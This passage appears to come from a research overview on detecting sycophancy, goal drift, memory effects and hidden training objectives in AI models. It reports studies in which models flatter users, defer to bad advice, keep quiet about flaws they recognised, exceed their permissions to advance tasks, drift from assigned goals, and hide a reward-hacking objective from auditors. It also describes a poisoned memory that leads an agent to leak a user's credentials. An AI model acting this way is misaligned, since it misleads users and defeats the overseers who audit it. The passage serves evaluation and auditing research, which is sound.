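An investigator without access to the training data can still look for this habit by reversing the user's opinion. Take a claim $X$, such as "this plan is ready to show to investors". In half of the runs the user says they believe $X$, and in the other half that they doubt it. Everything else stays the same. Then compute

$$S = P(\text{endorse } X \mid \text{user favours } X) - P(\text{endorse } X \mid \text{user opposes } X).$$

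If the user's opinion makes no difference, $S$ is 0. If the assistant always sides with the user, $S$ is 1.

The test must cover both sides of a question because an assistant may simply hold the opinion it expresses. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) prompted Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small and fairly old model, with opposite user opinions on 25 topics. The model agreed 90% of the time with a user who preferred books to films and disagreed about as often with a user who preferred films, which suggests a preference for books rather than flattery. On seven other topics, including cats against dogs and tea against coffee, it agreed with whichever side the user took 93% of the time on average. If rejecting one side counts as endorsing the other, $S$ is about 0 for books and films and about 0.86 for those seven topics.

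The investigator runs the test again without the persona to find out where a high $S$ comes from. The invented figures below show the percentage of runs in which each of three assistants endorses the plan. Each assistant has a persona that tells it to be an encouraging coach.

| Assistant | User favours the plan | User doubts the plan | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with persona | 90% | 35% | 0.55 |
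| A, without persona | 80% | 30% | 0.50 |
| B, with persona | 85% | 30% | 0.55 |
| B, without persona | 40% | 35% | 0.05 |
| C, with persona | 92% | 90% | 0.02 |
| C, without persona | 40% | 38% | 0.02 |

Assistant A follows the user's opinion almost as closely without the persona as with it, which points to training. In assistant B the effect nearly disappears without the persona, so its configuration is the more likely cause. (With 100 runs for each percentage, the standard error of B's 0.05 is about 0.07, so the true value could easily be zero.) Assistant C shows why $S$ is not enough on its own. Its persona makes it praise the plan whatever the user thinks, so $S$ stays near zero even though the praise is worthless. The persona's effect is visible in the percentages themselves.

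Neither result is conclusive. The persona might bring out a habit that assistant B learned in training, and running the same persona on a second model would help to check this. Removing the persona also reveals little if the assistant can still read a stored note that the user loves the plan. A user can try a rough version of the test in two fresh chats, but only someone who controls the instructions can remove the persona.

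*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) makes the same comparison using 4,950 prompts and 13 models, which responded both as generic assistants and as 275 different characters. It counts any validation of the user's opinion as sycophancy, even when the opinion is accurate, so the change in sycophancy between conditions is more informative than the level in either one.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a finding by Dubois et al. that phrasing the user's view as a question instead of an assertion substantially changes the measured sycophancy. A test in which one user asserts that a plan is good and another asks whether it might be bad would therefore mix the effect of the user's view with the effect of its phrasing.

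Counting endorsements also misses subtler ways of pleasing someone. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists several, including leaving out an uncomfortable concern and matching the user's level of certainty. The meal-delivery assistant does the first when it doesn't mention the loss. *Pander Score* (2026) gives the example of someone who is nearly certain that a deal will fail but tells a hopeful boss that it "might not work out but there is still hope". They move towards the boss's view without endorsing it. The investigator should therefore also compare how often the assistant mentions the loss to a keen user and to a doubtful one.

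Warmth is separate from agreement, and it cancels out of $S$ if the assistant is equally kind to keen and doubtful users. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) scores flattery and agreement on separate scales, and its main measure is the share of the assistant's points that support the user's initial leaning. On average across 30 decision tasks, the assistant leaned towards both flattery and agreement, but a different assistant could easily show one without the other.

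### When the user knows something the assistant doesn't

A high $S$ can be reasonable. Suppose the founder has lived in the neighbourhood for twenty years and gives an opinion on whether people there will pay for delivered meals. The assistant has no other information, so it starts at 50%. If people with that local knowledge are right 80% of the time, it should put the probability at 80% when the founder says yes and at 20% when the founder says no. An assistant that endorses the more probable answer would then agree with the founder in both cases and have an $S$ of 1 without any flattery.

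This is a good objection to using $S$ on its own, but an investigator can design the test to address it. The loss on each order follows from figures in the plan, not from the founder's enthusiasm, so $S$ should be close to zero on that question. A high value there is hard to justify as sensible deference. On questions where local knowledge matters, the investigator can vary the user's background. Sensible deference should shrink when the user has just moved to the city, but a habit of agreeing may not.

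It also helps to test how a model responds when the user is right. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compares a model's answer to a plain question with its answers when the user first states a correct or an incorrect opinion. It counts separately how often the opinion changes a wrong answer to a right one and how often it does the reverse. A model that weighs opinions well should accept many corrections and give up few right answers.

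Models can change their answers under pressure that carries almost no information. Laban et al., cited in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found that a bare "are you sure?" made models change their answer in 46% of classifications, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. A person who asks that may have spotted an error, so it is reasonable for the model to check its answer, but changing nearly half of the answers is much harder to justify.

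### Flattery compared with human judgement

Personal advice is harder to test because it has no answer key. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026, *Science*) instead used human judgements as the standard in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They gave 11 models everyday requests for advice, descriptions of harmful conduct, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

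The researchers chose 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. One poster had left rubbish in a park that had no bins. According to KIOS's *AI's a suck up*, the forum blamed the poster, while models replied, in effect, that hanging the rubbish on a tree was reasonable. The models endorsed statements about harmful conduct, including deception and forging a supervisor's signature, 47% of the time on average.

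The human rate on the Reddit posts is 0% because the researchers selected posts that people had condemned. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint) reports that the models had to choose one of two verdicts on these posts. A model that chose at random would have sided with the poster about half the time, so the 51% could come from poor judgement as well as from flattery. Researchers could separate the two by asking for a verdict on the same quarrel as told by the other person. The 47% is a share of only the replies that explicitly approved or disapproved, which for the median model meant 1,432 of the 6,560 statements. The preprint reports that, with other ways of counting, models still endorsed actions much more often than people did.

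The comparison with humans on everyday advice is stronger evidence that models tend to side with the user in general, though the models tested are no longer new. The preprint lists GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven open-weight models, all tested between March and August 2025.

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant over eight rounds. Participants who got affirming replies rated themselves as more in the right than those who got disapproving ones, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the live chat. They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise repair things, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. In letters to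 the other person, 50% of those who got affirming replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who got disapproving ones.

The flattery in the live experiment came from instructions rather than training. Cheng and colleagues say in the preprint that they told GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified. Flattery produced by a prompt can mislead a user just as badly as flattery learned from a reward model. The experiment also had no neutral group, so nobody can tell how much of the difference in results came from the affirmation and how much from the criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in the *Science* version and add that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

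Participants generally didn't notice that the assistant was biased. Many described the affirming assistant as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and according to the preprint such remarks were about equally common in both groups. Each person saw replies from only one assistant, so they had nothing to compare it with. Participants rated the affirming replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, and in the two experiments for which the paper gives a percentage, they were 13% more likely to want to use the assistant again. In the experiment that measured perceived objectivity, the effect was larger among people who thought the adviser was more objective.

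One of the imagined-dispute experiments varied the tone separately, so that some people read a warm, informal reply and others a machine-like one with the same content. Siding with people affected how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends, but the tone made no significant difference to either. An operator who responds to complaints about flattery by making the assistant sound colder may therefore not reduce the harm.

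### Agents that follow bad advice

An assistant that carries out tasks can act on a user's mistake as well as agree with it. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, measures how much damage this does. It adds a confident but wrong suggestion from the user to existing tests for agents, such as "I think the issue is in..." followed by the wrong place, and leaves the task and scoring unchanged. For most of the tests, an AI model that has seen the correct solution writes the suggestion. The task is still solvable because the agent can ignore the suggestion.

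Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest drop, from a 67.4% success rate on command-line tasks to 36.0%. The table below shows the change in score for three other models as a percentage of each model's original score.

| Test | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | −26.5% | −11.2% | −22.7% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | −10.5% | −16.1% | −20.5% |
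| Longer software tasks (SWE-bench Pro) | +2.4% | −16.2% | −16.5% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | −20.0% | −9.1% | −24.2% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | −6.3% | −8.7% | −15.9% |
| Research with tools (MCP-Atlas) | −17.8% | −6.0% | −20.6% |

Claude Opus 4.8 held up best overall, but the comparison between companies' models is rough. On the command-line tasks, for example, the Gemini models wrote their own misleading suggestions, while Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the ones shown to the Claude and GPT models.

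A lower score doesn't have to mean sycophancy, since the agent may have been unable to see what was wrong with the advice. When Wu and colleagues had a model classify the cases of open compliance, the most common type was accepting the suggestion without examining it, which made up 54 to 89% of cases depending on the agent. Appeals to the user's authority made up 10% or less. Since every suggestion came from the user, we can't tell from the scores whether the agents were deferring to the user or were just distracted. Putting the same suggestion in a web page or a code comment would be a useful control.

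The customer-service test gives better evidence of deference, because the researchers could compare the agent's reasoning with what it told the customer. In about 92% of runs, the Gemini models recognized in their reasoning the flaw in the request or the rule against it. Yet in 23 to 34% of those runs, depending on the model, the agent never voiced its disagreement. Neither ignorance nor respect for what the customer might know easily explains this.

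Wu and colleagues also changed the instructions, so part of their study resembles the test with and without a persona. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.2% of the software bugs without bad advice from the user and 68.8% with it. When the system prompt also ordered the agent to follow the user's suggestions exactly, the rate fell to 50.2%. Bad advice therefore does some damage even without an order to comply, and an operator can make the damage much worse with a few sentences. A general warning about misguided requests helped in most cases, but it did not help Gemini 3.1 Pro on the software bugs.

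Agents sometimes presented the user's bad idea as their own. In one run the user suggested changing the `stack` method in a Python library, and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote, "My gut feeling is that the issue lies within the stack method itself". Wu and colleagues had a model count such claims in two agents' runs on the same bug-fixing tasks with and without the suggestion, since an agent might have thought of the idea anyway. Both agents made these claims more than twice as often when the user had made the suggestion. A colleague who read only the agent's notes would blame the agent's judgement for a mistake that came from the user's first message.

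## Goals that shift during long runs and through stored memory

An assistant's behaviour can also change partway through its work while its weights and written instructions stay the same. In the meal-delivery example, the assistant would point out the loss on each order in the first days and later stop. Such a change comes from text that has entered or left the model's input.

One possibility is dilution. The user's request to check the figures is one line among a few hundred on the first day and one among many thousands after two weeks, so it may have less influence on each reply. Imitation can add to this, because a record of thirty cheerful replies makes another cheerful reply more likely.

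Some software replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary, which can omit an instruction altogether. For example, the summary may record that the user hopes to launch in spring but leave out the instruction to check the figures. Instructions given in the chat are more likely to be lost than those in the system prompt, which the software normally sends again with every request. Someone with the full log can test whether the omission caused the assistant's behaviour by putting the missing instruction back and running the next request again.

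Stored memory can carry a change into later sessions. If the assistant once saved a note that talk of losses discourages the user, a new chat begins with that note already in place. (An agent that edits its own persona file can carry a change forward in much the same way.)

### Early measurements of drift

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different personas. One copy might be told to reply only in French, and the other to be full of joy. To measure how well a copy kept its persona at a given round, the researchers went back to that point in the log and replaced the other copy's message with a fixed question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. A program then scored the answer, for example by how much of it was in French. Because the question was always the same,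 a change of topic couldn't explain a change in the score.

In 200 conversations with another copy of itself, LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted significantly from its persona within eight rounds and gradually took on the other copy's persona.

Li and colleagues suspected that persona drift was caused by changes in attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier piece of text as it writes the next. In a smaller model of the same family, the share of attention on the system prompt dropped sharply from one turn to the next and stayed roughly level within a turn. The published plot shows only one of the model's many attention heads, the components that compute these weights, and the researchers describe the drop as co-occurring with persona drift. Boosting attention to the system prompt gave a better balance between keeping the persona and performing well than two other remedies did, which somewhat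 supports the explanation.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goals instead of style. Their agents managed a share portfolio for a fictional firm. The system prompt gave them a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in, and they then received emails and news articles in favour of a competing goal, such as profit. In some runs, the agent first had to pursue profit as a means to its original goal, then return to that goal. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. All four models drifted to some degree, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps.

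Claude 3.5 Sonnet's good result came when researchers emphatically told the agent to pursue one goal and completely ignore the other. In a simpler test, they told it only that its goal was profit and gave it emails in favour of lower emissions. The same model scored above 0.9 on a drift scale from 0 to 1. A claim that a model does or doesn't drift is therefore hard to interpret without the wording of its instructions.

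Arike and colleagues also investigated why the agents drifted. They replaced the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token, which kept the same amount of text between the instruction and the later decisions but gave the agent no actions to imitate. The agents drifted much less in nearly every case. They then restored the user's messages and replaced the agent's own replies with random strings. The agent did worse as the number of random replies in its context grew, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier replies.

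Most of the correlations behind that second result were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive. Their first test also doesn't fully rule out dilution, because it added a lot of text but only one turn, and Li and colleagues found that attention fell between turns.

### Newer models and inherited drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the share-trading test on newer models. They score drift at each step $t$ as

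$$D_t = 0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{A_t - M_t}{T_t},$$

where $A_t$ is the money in shares that fit the assigned goal, $M_t$ is the money in shares that conflict with it, and $T_t$ is the total budget. Suppose an agent with $100 million has put $70 million into shares that fit its goal and $20 million into shares that don't, and has left $10 million in cash. Its score is $0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. An agent that invests everything as instructed scores 0, and one that invests everything against its instructions scores 1.

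An agent that does nothing and keeps all its money in cash scores 0.5, the same as one that splits its money evenly between the two kinds of shares. An investigator therefore still has to look at the trades to tell a change of goal from a failure to act. An agent can recover from early mistakes, though, because each step gets its own score. Arike and colleagues instead added up investments over the whole test period, so early mistakes kept counting.

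The newer models, which included GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, had profit as their goal and faced constant pressure to care about emissions. They showed only minor fluctuations over 30 steps, and only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted.

Menon and colleagues then gave each newer model the log of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, and had it take over for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a harder version, where the log also included a long phase spent on the other goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to a score of 0. Most of the others put new money into the right shares but failed to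 sell the wrong ones they had inherited.

The takeover runs under pressure all used one log from GPT-4o-mini, so they don't show how often a typical log would have this effect. The results also depend on the task. When Menon and colleagues had agents order the queue in a hospital emergency room, most models recovered after a takeover. Developers have also released stronger models since these tests.

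Even so, the result matters for products that change models during a conversation. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, switched it between models from several providers. A model that behaves well in every test where it works alone might still continue a quarrel that a weaker model started.

In another experiment, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps and left the earlier log in place. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch to the new goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, and the reasoning version of Claude mostly did too. If an operator deletes the line about encouraging founders in the middle of the two-week conversation, the flattery might continue because the assistant is imitating the replies it wrote while the line was there. The operator could easily conclude,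 wrongly, that the line had no effect. The comparison with and without an instruction should therefore start from a fresh session.

### Drift towards what the model already prefers

Training can influence the direction of drift. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents instructions that favoured one value over another. One instruction told the agent to write passwords directly into a program's code to make testing convenient, and its opposite forbade this. The instruction was in an AGENTS.md file, which the agent software copied into the system prompt. Each run had twelve requests in random order. In some experiments, the code included comments with arguments against the instruction.

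The researchers ran each experiment ten times with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 were much more likely to break an instruction when doing so served security or privacy than when it went against them. GPT-5 mini showed the clearest trend. It was told to save time by skipping a repeated login check, but when the code contained comments in favor of security, it was breaking that instruction in every run by the ninth request. Under pressure, Grok Code Fast 1 instead broke an instruction to protect privacy by exporting user records without anonymizing them.

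The requests came in random order, so harder tasks at the end can't explain the trend. Violations probably increased because of the accumulating text, while the difference between opposite instructions points to preferences from training. Violations should fall again in a fresh session without the comments, but the preference would remain in the weights and could affect behaviour again when similar comments build up.

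Some of the measured violations may have been mistakes. In the password experiment, the scoring program looked for the listed passwords and counted their absence as a violation, so an agent that forgot the instruction got the same score as one that rejected it. GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 broke the convenience instruction more often over time even without hostile comments, but an AI judge checking for deliberate violations didn't confirm that these were deliberate. Saebo and colleagues suggest that the agents may simply have failed to follow the instruction.

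An agent can also break a rule while keeping its original goal. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), three AI judges examined 600 runs in which an agent had exceeded its permissions. They classified 85.4% of the first violations as steps that advanced the task with no evidence of an error that might explain them, and another 12.0% as steps that advanced the task but did show such evidence. These are AI judgements of the agents' actions, not direct evidence of their goals, but they suggest that many agents first break a rule because it obstructs the task.

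### Memories that affect unrelated tasks

A memory can be accurate and still push an assistant off course. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examines notes about a user's personality, such as impatience or concern about cost, that have no bearing on the task at hand. Each model performs the same task with no memories, with neutral ones and with biased ones, five times each. The measure of drift is

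$$\Delta = r_b - r_n,$$

where $r_b$ and $r_n$ are the rates of degraded tool calls with biased and neutral memories. If an agent chose unsafe settings in 70% of runs with biased notes and 20% with neutral ones, $\Delta$ would be 0.5. The neutral notes are a useful control because merely adding memories might change how a model behaves. Every model in the study drifted when it received the biased notes directly.

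*Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with and without long-term memory, testing memory systems including OpenClaw's. Its sycophancy figures show how often a model went along with the user's stored beliefs when it should have given an objective answer or a correction. The tool-call figures show how often personal notes were followed by poor choices of safety settings, such as approval steps.

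| Failure rate | Without memory | With OpenClaw's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, average of six models | 19.3% | 44.3% |
| Sycophancy, GPT-5.1 | 2.5% | 8.5% |
| Sycophancy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.5% | 42.0% |
| Tool calls, average of six models | 38.6% | 61.0% |
| Tool calls, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.9% | 77.1% |

These rates don't estimate how often the failures happen in ordinary use. For example, *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, the source of the tool-call tests, generated its 105 scenarios with an automated adversarial process. Its introduction also gives a memory-free average of 5.1% for tool calls, which doesn't match its results table. GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak model, judged the answers. The comparison does show that memory can greatly increase flattery without any change to the model or its instructions.

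### Faulty data that looks like drift

An assistant may also change its advice because it has started to receive false information. Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDrift*, studied this in agents that recommend investments. In a later version of the paper, *Sell Me This Stock*, they ran 23-turn advisory conversations twice on each of eight models, once with clean market data from the agent's tools and once with manipulated data. With the manipulated data, the agents made recommendations that didn't match the user's stated risk tolerance in 65 to 99% of turns.

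The two runs differed in their data, which could explain the mismatch without any change in the agent's goal. Someone who read only the advice, though, might conclude that a careful adviser had started to prefer risk. Standard quality scores measure whether a recommendation is generally relevant and don't distinguish risky shares from safe ones. They therefore hardly changed between the runs, and an operator who watched only those scores would have missed the problem.

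In the meal-delivery case, if the tool that reads the founder's spreadsheet started leaving out delivery costs on the fifth day, the assistant's criticism would probably stop. The conversation would be longer by then and the assistant would have more stored notes, so the change could easily look like drift. An investigator can check by rerunning the request with the correct spreadsheet figures and the same conversation and notes.

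*Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) sorts 20 failed runs of one commercial research agent by who would have to fix them. Thirteen failures came from the agent's policy, which a compliance department could rewrite, four from the model and three from tools. The sample is too small to show how common each cause is, but most of these failures didn't require a different model.

### Resetting and replaying

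An investigator can tell many of these causes apart by plotting the behaviour over time and then repeating the same request in a fresh session, first with the stored memory and then without it. These are the simplest predictions:

| Cause | Over a long run | Fresh session with memory | Fresh session without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed persona or trained objective | No trend | Behaviour remains | Behaviour remains |
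| Drift within the conversation | Grows | Disappears | Disappears |
| Change stored in memory | May grow as notes accumulate | Remains | Disappears |
| Faulty tool data | Starts when the data goes wrong | Remains until someone fixes the tool | Remains until someone fixes the tool |

For the plot, the investigator should ask the same question at each point, as Li and colleagues did, and discard both the question and the answer before the conversation continues. Otherwise the repeated question becomes part of the history and may remind the assistant of its instructions.

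Suppose the founder's operator asks the assistant for an opinion on the plan 50 times under each of three conditions. In this made-up example, the assistant mentions the loss in 5 replies at the end of the old conversation, 12 in a fresh session with its notes, and 41 in a fresh session without them. Removing the notes raises the rate by 58 percentage points (standard error about 8), so the notes clearly matter. Clearing the conversation raises it by only 14 points (standard error about 7), which could be chance. The nine replies that omit the loss even in a fresh session without notes need another explanation, such as the persona or training.

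Repeating the replay matters even more for agents that use tools. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* cites the DFAH-Bench test, in which repeated runs of the same financial task reached the same decision 94 to 95% of the time but made the identical sequence of tool calls only 67 to 69% of the time. Different tool calls in a single replay are therefore weak evidence that the deleted memory mattered.

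A reset can also be misleading. If a hidden objective takes effect only when the user talks of giving up, the behaviour would disappear in a fresh session that contains only the business plan, so it would look like drift. The investigator should also include the user's remark about giving up in a short new conversation. If the behaviour returns straight away, it didn't need a long build-up.

Removing all the notes at once doesn't show which one was responsible. In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) restore an agent to its exact state just before an action and run it forward twice, once with its original memories and once with a single memory neutralized. An AI model neutralizes the memory by rewriting it to remove the suspect instruction while keeping harmless facts. They then compare the agent's next action and the final outcome between the two runs.

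In an airline-booking example, one memory looks suspicious and scores highly for relevance and attention, but has no effect on what the agent does. Another looks routine but contains an attacker's payment address. Only neutralizing the second memory stops the agent from leaking the user's credentials. A memory can be prominent in the model's input without causing the action, so attention and relevance scores can't replace replaying the run with the memory neutralized.

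Replays can require many runs. Examining one decision with four memories and three repeats takes 15 runs, three with the original memories and three with each memory neutralized in turn. Changing one memory at a time can also miss a cause that appears in two memories, since one may sustain the behaviour when the other is neutralized.

Pan and colleagues trained a smaller model to predict the results of replays, to avoid running them while an agent is in use. On the hardest of three test sets, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, the smaller model caught 55% of the harmful memories at a setting that also flagged 10% of the harmless ones. About 4% of the memories were harmful, so out of 1,000 memories it would correctly flag about 23 and wrongly flag about 96. That may be accurate enough for choosing which memories to replay, but a flag alone is poor evidence of a cause.

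### Scoring each step of a run

Another method goes through the log of a completed run and estimates how much each step contributed to a particular action. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, call this agentic attribution. They show the model the log one piece at a time, where a piece might be a user message, a retrieved memory or a tool result. After each piece $i$, they calculate how probable the model now finds the action $a$ that the agent eventually took. The piece's score is its gain,

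$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \ldots, C_i) - \log p(a \mid C_1, \ldots, C_{i-1}),$$

where $C_1$ to $C_i$ are the pieces revealed so far. If a message raises the probability of the action from 1% to 20%, its gain is $\ln 20$, or about 3.0.

The method then scores each sentence in the most influential pieces by adding two quantities. The first is how much the log-probability of the action falls when the sentence is missing. The second is how the action's log-probability given only that sentence compares with its log-probability given all the text up to that point.

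One example from Qian and colleagues is a family finance assistant told to be extremely frugal. The user ignores its advice, buys an expensive gaming laptop and later reports that the laptop has saved money and helped them earn $800. When the user asks about a $1,000 office chair, the assistant recommends it. The user's report about the laptop gets the highest score of any step, and the sentence about the $800 ranks first within it. Qian and colleagues call this value drift and suggest that the assistant generalized too far from one success. An investigator could check this by deleting the user's report and asking about the chair again.

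There is still little evidence for the method. Qian and colleagues tested it on eight runs of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that they had constructed themselves. In 94% of cases, human annotators had also chosen the sentence that the method ranked highest. But the annotators were judging which sentences had probably influenced the agent, so the figure measures agreement with people's expectations, and a method that found a real but surprising cause would score lower.

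The gains also depend on the order of entries in the log. If two notes give the same encouragement, the earlier one may show most of the gain because the later one adds little. The investigator also needs the model's probability for a given piece of text. Anyone running an open-weight model can calculate this, but a commercial service may not provide it.

Gains are most informative when an action starts out improbable and one later step makes it likely. If the finance assistant had been likely to recommend the chair from the first line of the log, no later step would have had a large gain. The investigator would then need to examine the system prompt and the model's training.

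## Objectives hidden by training, and audits that look for them

Training can leave a model with an aim that nobody wrote down. Post-training rewards particular answers, but the model may learn something more general. For example, a model rewarded for praising business plans may learn just to praise them, or it may learn to do whatever brings founders back, including praising their plans. Both lessons would produce the same answers during training, and neither would appear in a system prompt, a persona file or a stored note.

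*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as having an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing that objective across a wide variety of settings, including ones absent from its training. This definition covers only behaviour, so it doesn't require the model to want anything or to store its aim in any particular form.

### A model trained to please its grader

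Marks and colleagues wanted to find out whether auditors could uncover a hidden objective, so they needed a model whose objective they already knew. They made one from Claude 3.5 Haiku, starting with a list of 52 invented errors in reward models. According to the list, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and to Python code that uses an unidiomatic naming style for variables, and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor.

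The researchers first gave the model extra pre-training on machine-written documents that presented these errors as fact. The documents looked like paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs, and some cited a fictional Oxford study. After this stage the model knew about the errors but didn't yet exploit them. The researchers then trained it to exploit 47 of the 52, first with example answers and then with reinforcement learning. They filtered out examples where any of the other five errors could have applied, and the reward did not depend on those five.

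One of the 47 errors helped to hide the rest. According to the documents, reward models give extremely low scores to answers that admit that flaws in RLHF might affect a model's behaviour. Reinforcement learning also included hostile questioning, so the model practised not revealing its objective.

### Habits or an objective

A model that exploits the 47 trained errors might have learned 47 separate habits. The five held-out errors provide the test. For each error, Marks and colleagues calculated

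$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{replies that exploit the error}}{\text{replies that could have exploited it}}.$$

The model showed the five held-out behaviours substantially more often during the later training, although that training never rewarded them. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) points out that nothing connects the 52 behaviours except the model's knowledge that reward models score them highly. A habit of adding chocolate to recipes, for instance, wouldn't lead a model to end poems with a verse about the poem itself, which was one of the five. We would expect the increase if the model aimed to please reward models, but not if it had only learned separate habits.

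Marks and colleagues also tried errors that the model had never heard of. They gave it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models liked some new feature, such as needless code blocks, and then asked about a different article. In control runs, the article attributed the same liking to one of four other groups, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. The score was

$$C = P(\text{feature} \mid \text{reward models like it}) - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} P(\text{feature} \mid \text{group } k \text{ likes it}).$$

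A model that had just become more suggestible would add code blocks no matter who liked them, and $C$ would stay near zero. $C$ was near zero for the original Claude 3.5 Haiku and after training on the documents alone, then rose throughout the later training. When the researchers left out only the documents, the model exploited held-out and new errors much less, so learning what reward models score highly seems to have mattered.

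The training method matters too. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the procedure on Llama 3.3 70B. The model generalized to the held-out errors when training contrasted high-reward answers with low-reward ones, but not when it was trained only to copy the high-reward answers. Knowing which answers a developer rewarded is therefore not enough to tell whether the model has learned a habit or an aim.

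These results may also mean that the model learned to play the AI in the documents, since some of them describe AI tools that already behave as the biased reward models prefer. On the persona selection account, that AI would be a character whose goal is a high score. An auditor would expect much the same behaviour under either reading.

The method carries over to the meal-delivery assistant. An investigator could show the assistant an article reporting that people return more often to assistants that leave work unfinished, then ask for a complete pitch. Control runs would use an article reporting that investors prefer unfinished work. If the assistant leaves out more of the pitch only after the first article, the change could come from an engagement objective but not from a habit of praise. A null result would be less informative, because the model may not have believed the article.

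### Four teams and one model

Marks and colleagues then gave their model to four teams who knew nothing about its objective. Each team first looked for anything worrying, then had to explain why the model ended poems with a verse about the poem and list other behaviours with the same cause. To pass, a team had to attribute the behaviour to known errors in reward models and identify more than 90% of those errors.

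| Team | Access | Hours until the discovery | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation through an API only | No discovery after 14+ | 70+ |

The three teams with training data all succeeded by finding the invented documents. These made up about one in 10,000 of the 4.5 million pre-training texts they received. Once a team had found a few, it could search for the others or ask the model about errors in reward models.

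One researcher on Team 1 made the discovery in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into recognizable concepts, to see which concepts became active. One of those concepts led the researcher to the documents. Team 2 first catalogued the model's odd habits and reached a similar concept less directly.

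Team 3 wrote the opening of the model's reply, a technique known as prefilling. The opening imitated private notes and broke off at "I should remember not to mention". In hundreds of continuations, the model brought up reward models and the Oxford study, which gave the team words to search for in the data. The team found the documents slightly sooner by luck, because the program that wrote them kept reusing the name Carlos Mendoza, which also appeared in another part of the training data.

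Team 4 identified less than 15% of the behaviours and never found their cause. Marks and colleagues think the team had too many possible explanations to search through. Without the training data, for example, it couldn't rule out that someone had trained each quirk directly.

Comparing Teams 3 and 4 is the most useful way to judge what kind of access matters. Team 3 had the weights but in practice only conversed with the model, so the training data probably made the difference. But the teams also varied in size and background, and Team 4 came from outside Anthropic, so one game isn't enough to be sure. Anthropic also acknowledges that real training data may contain no small set of documents that explains the problem.

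Team 1's quick success is weaker evidence for sparse autoencoders than it first seems. Marks and colleagues later used the same sentence as a query in an ordinary search by meaning, with no access to the model, and one of the documents came up as the 20th result. The autoencoder did better when the starting point was an example of the behaviour, such as a recipe with chocolate in it, because a search with that recipe mostly returns other recipes.

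### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

An experiment with one model and four teams is small, and people can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some versions flatter users, some defer to users who are wrong, and some steer conversations so that the user becomes attached to the model. Others give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everybody else normally.

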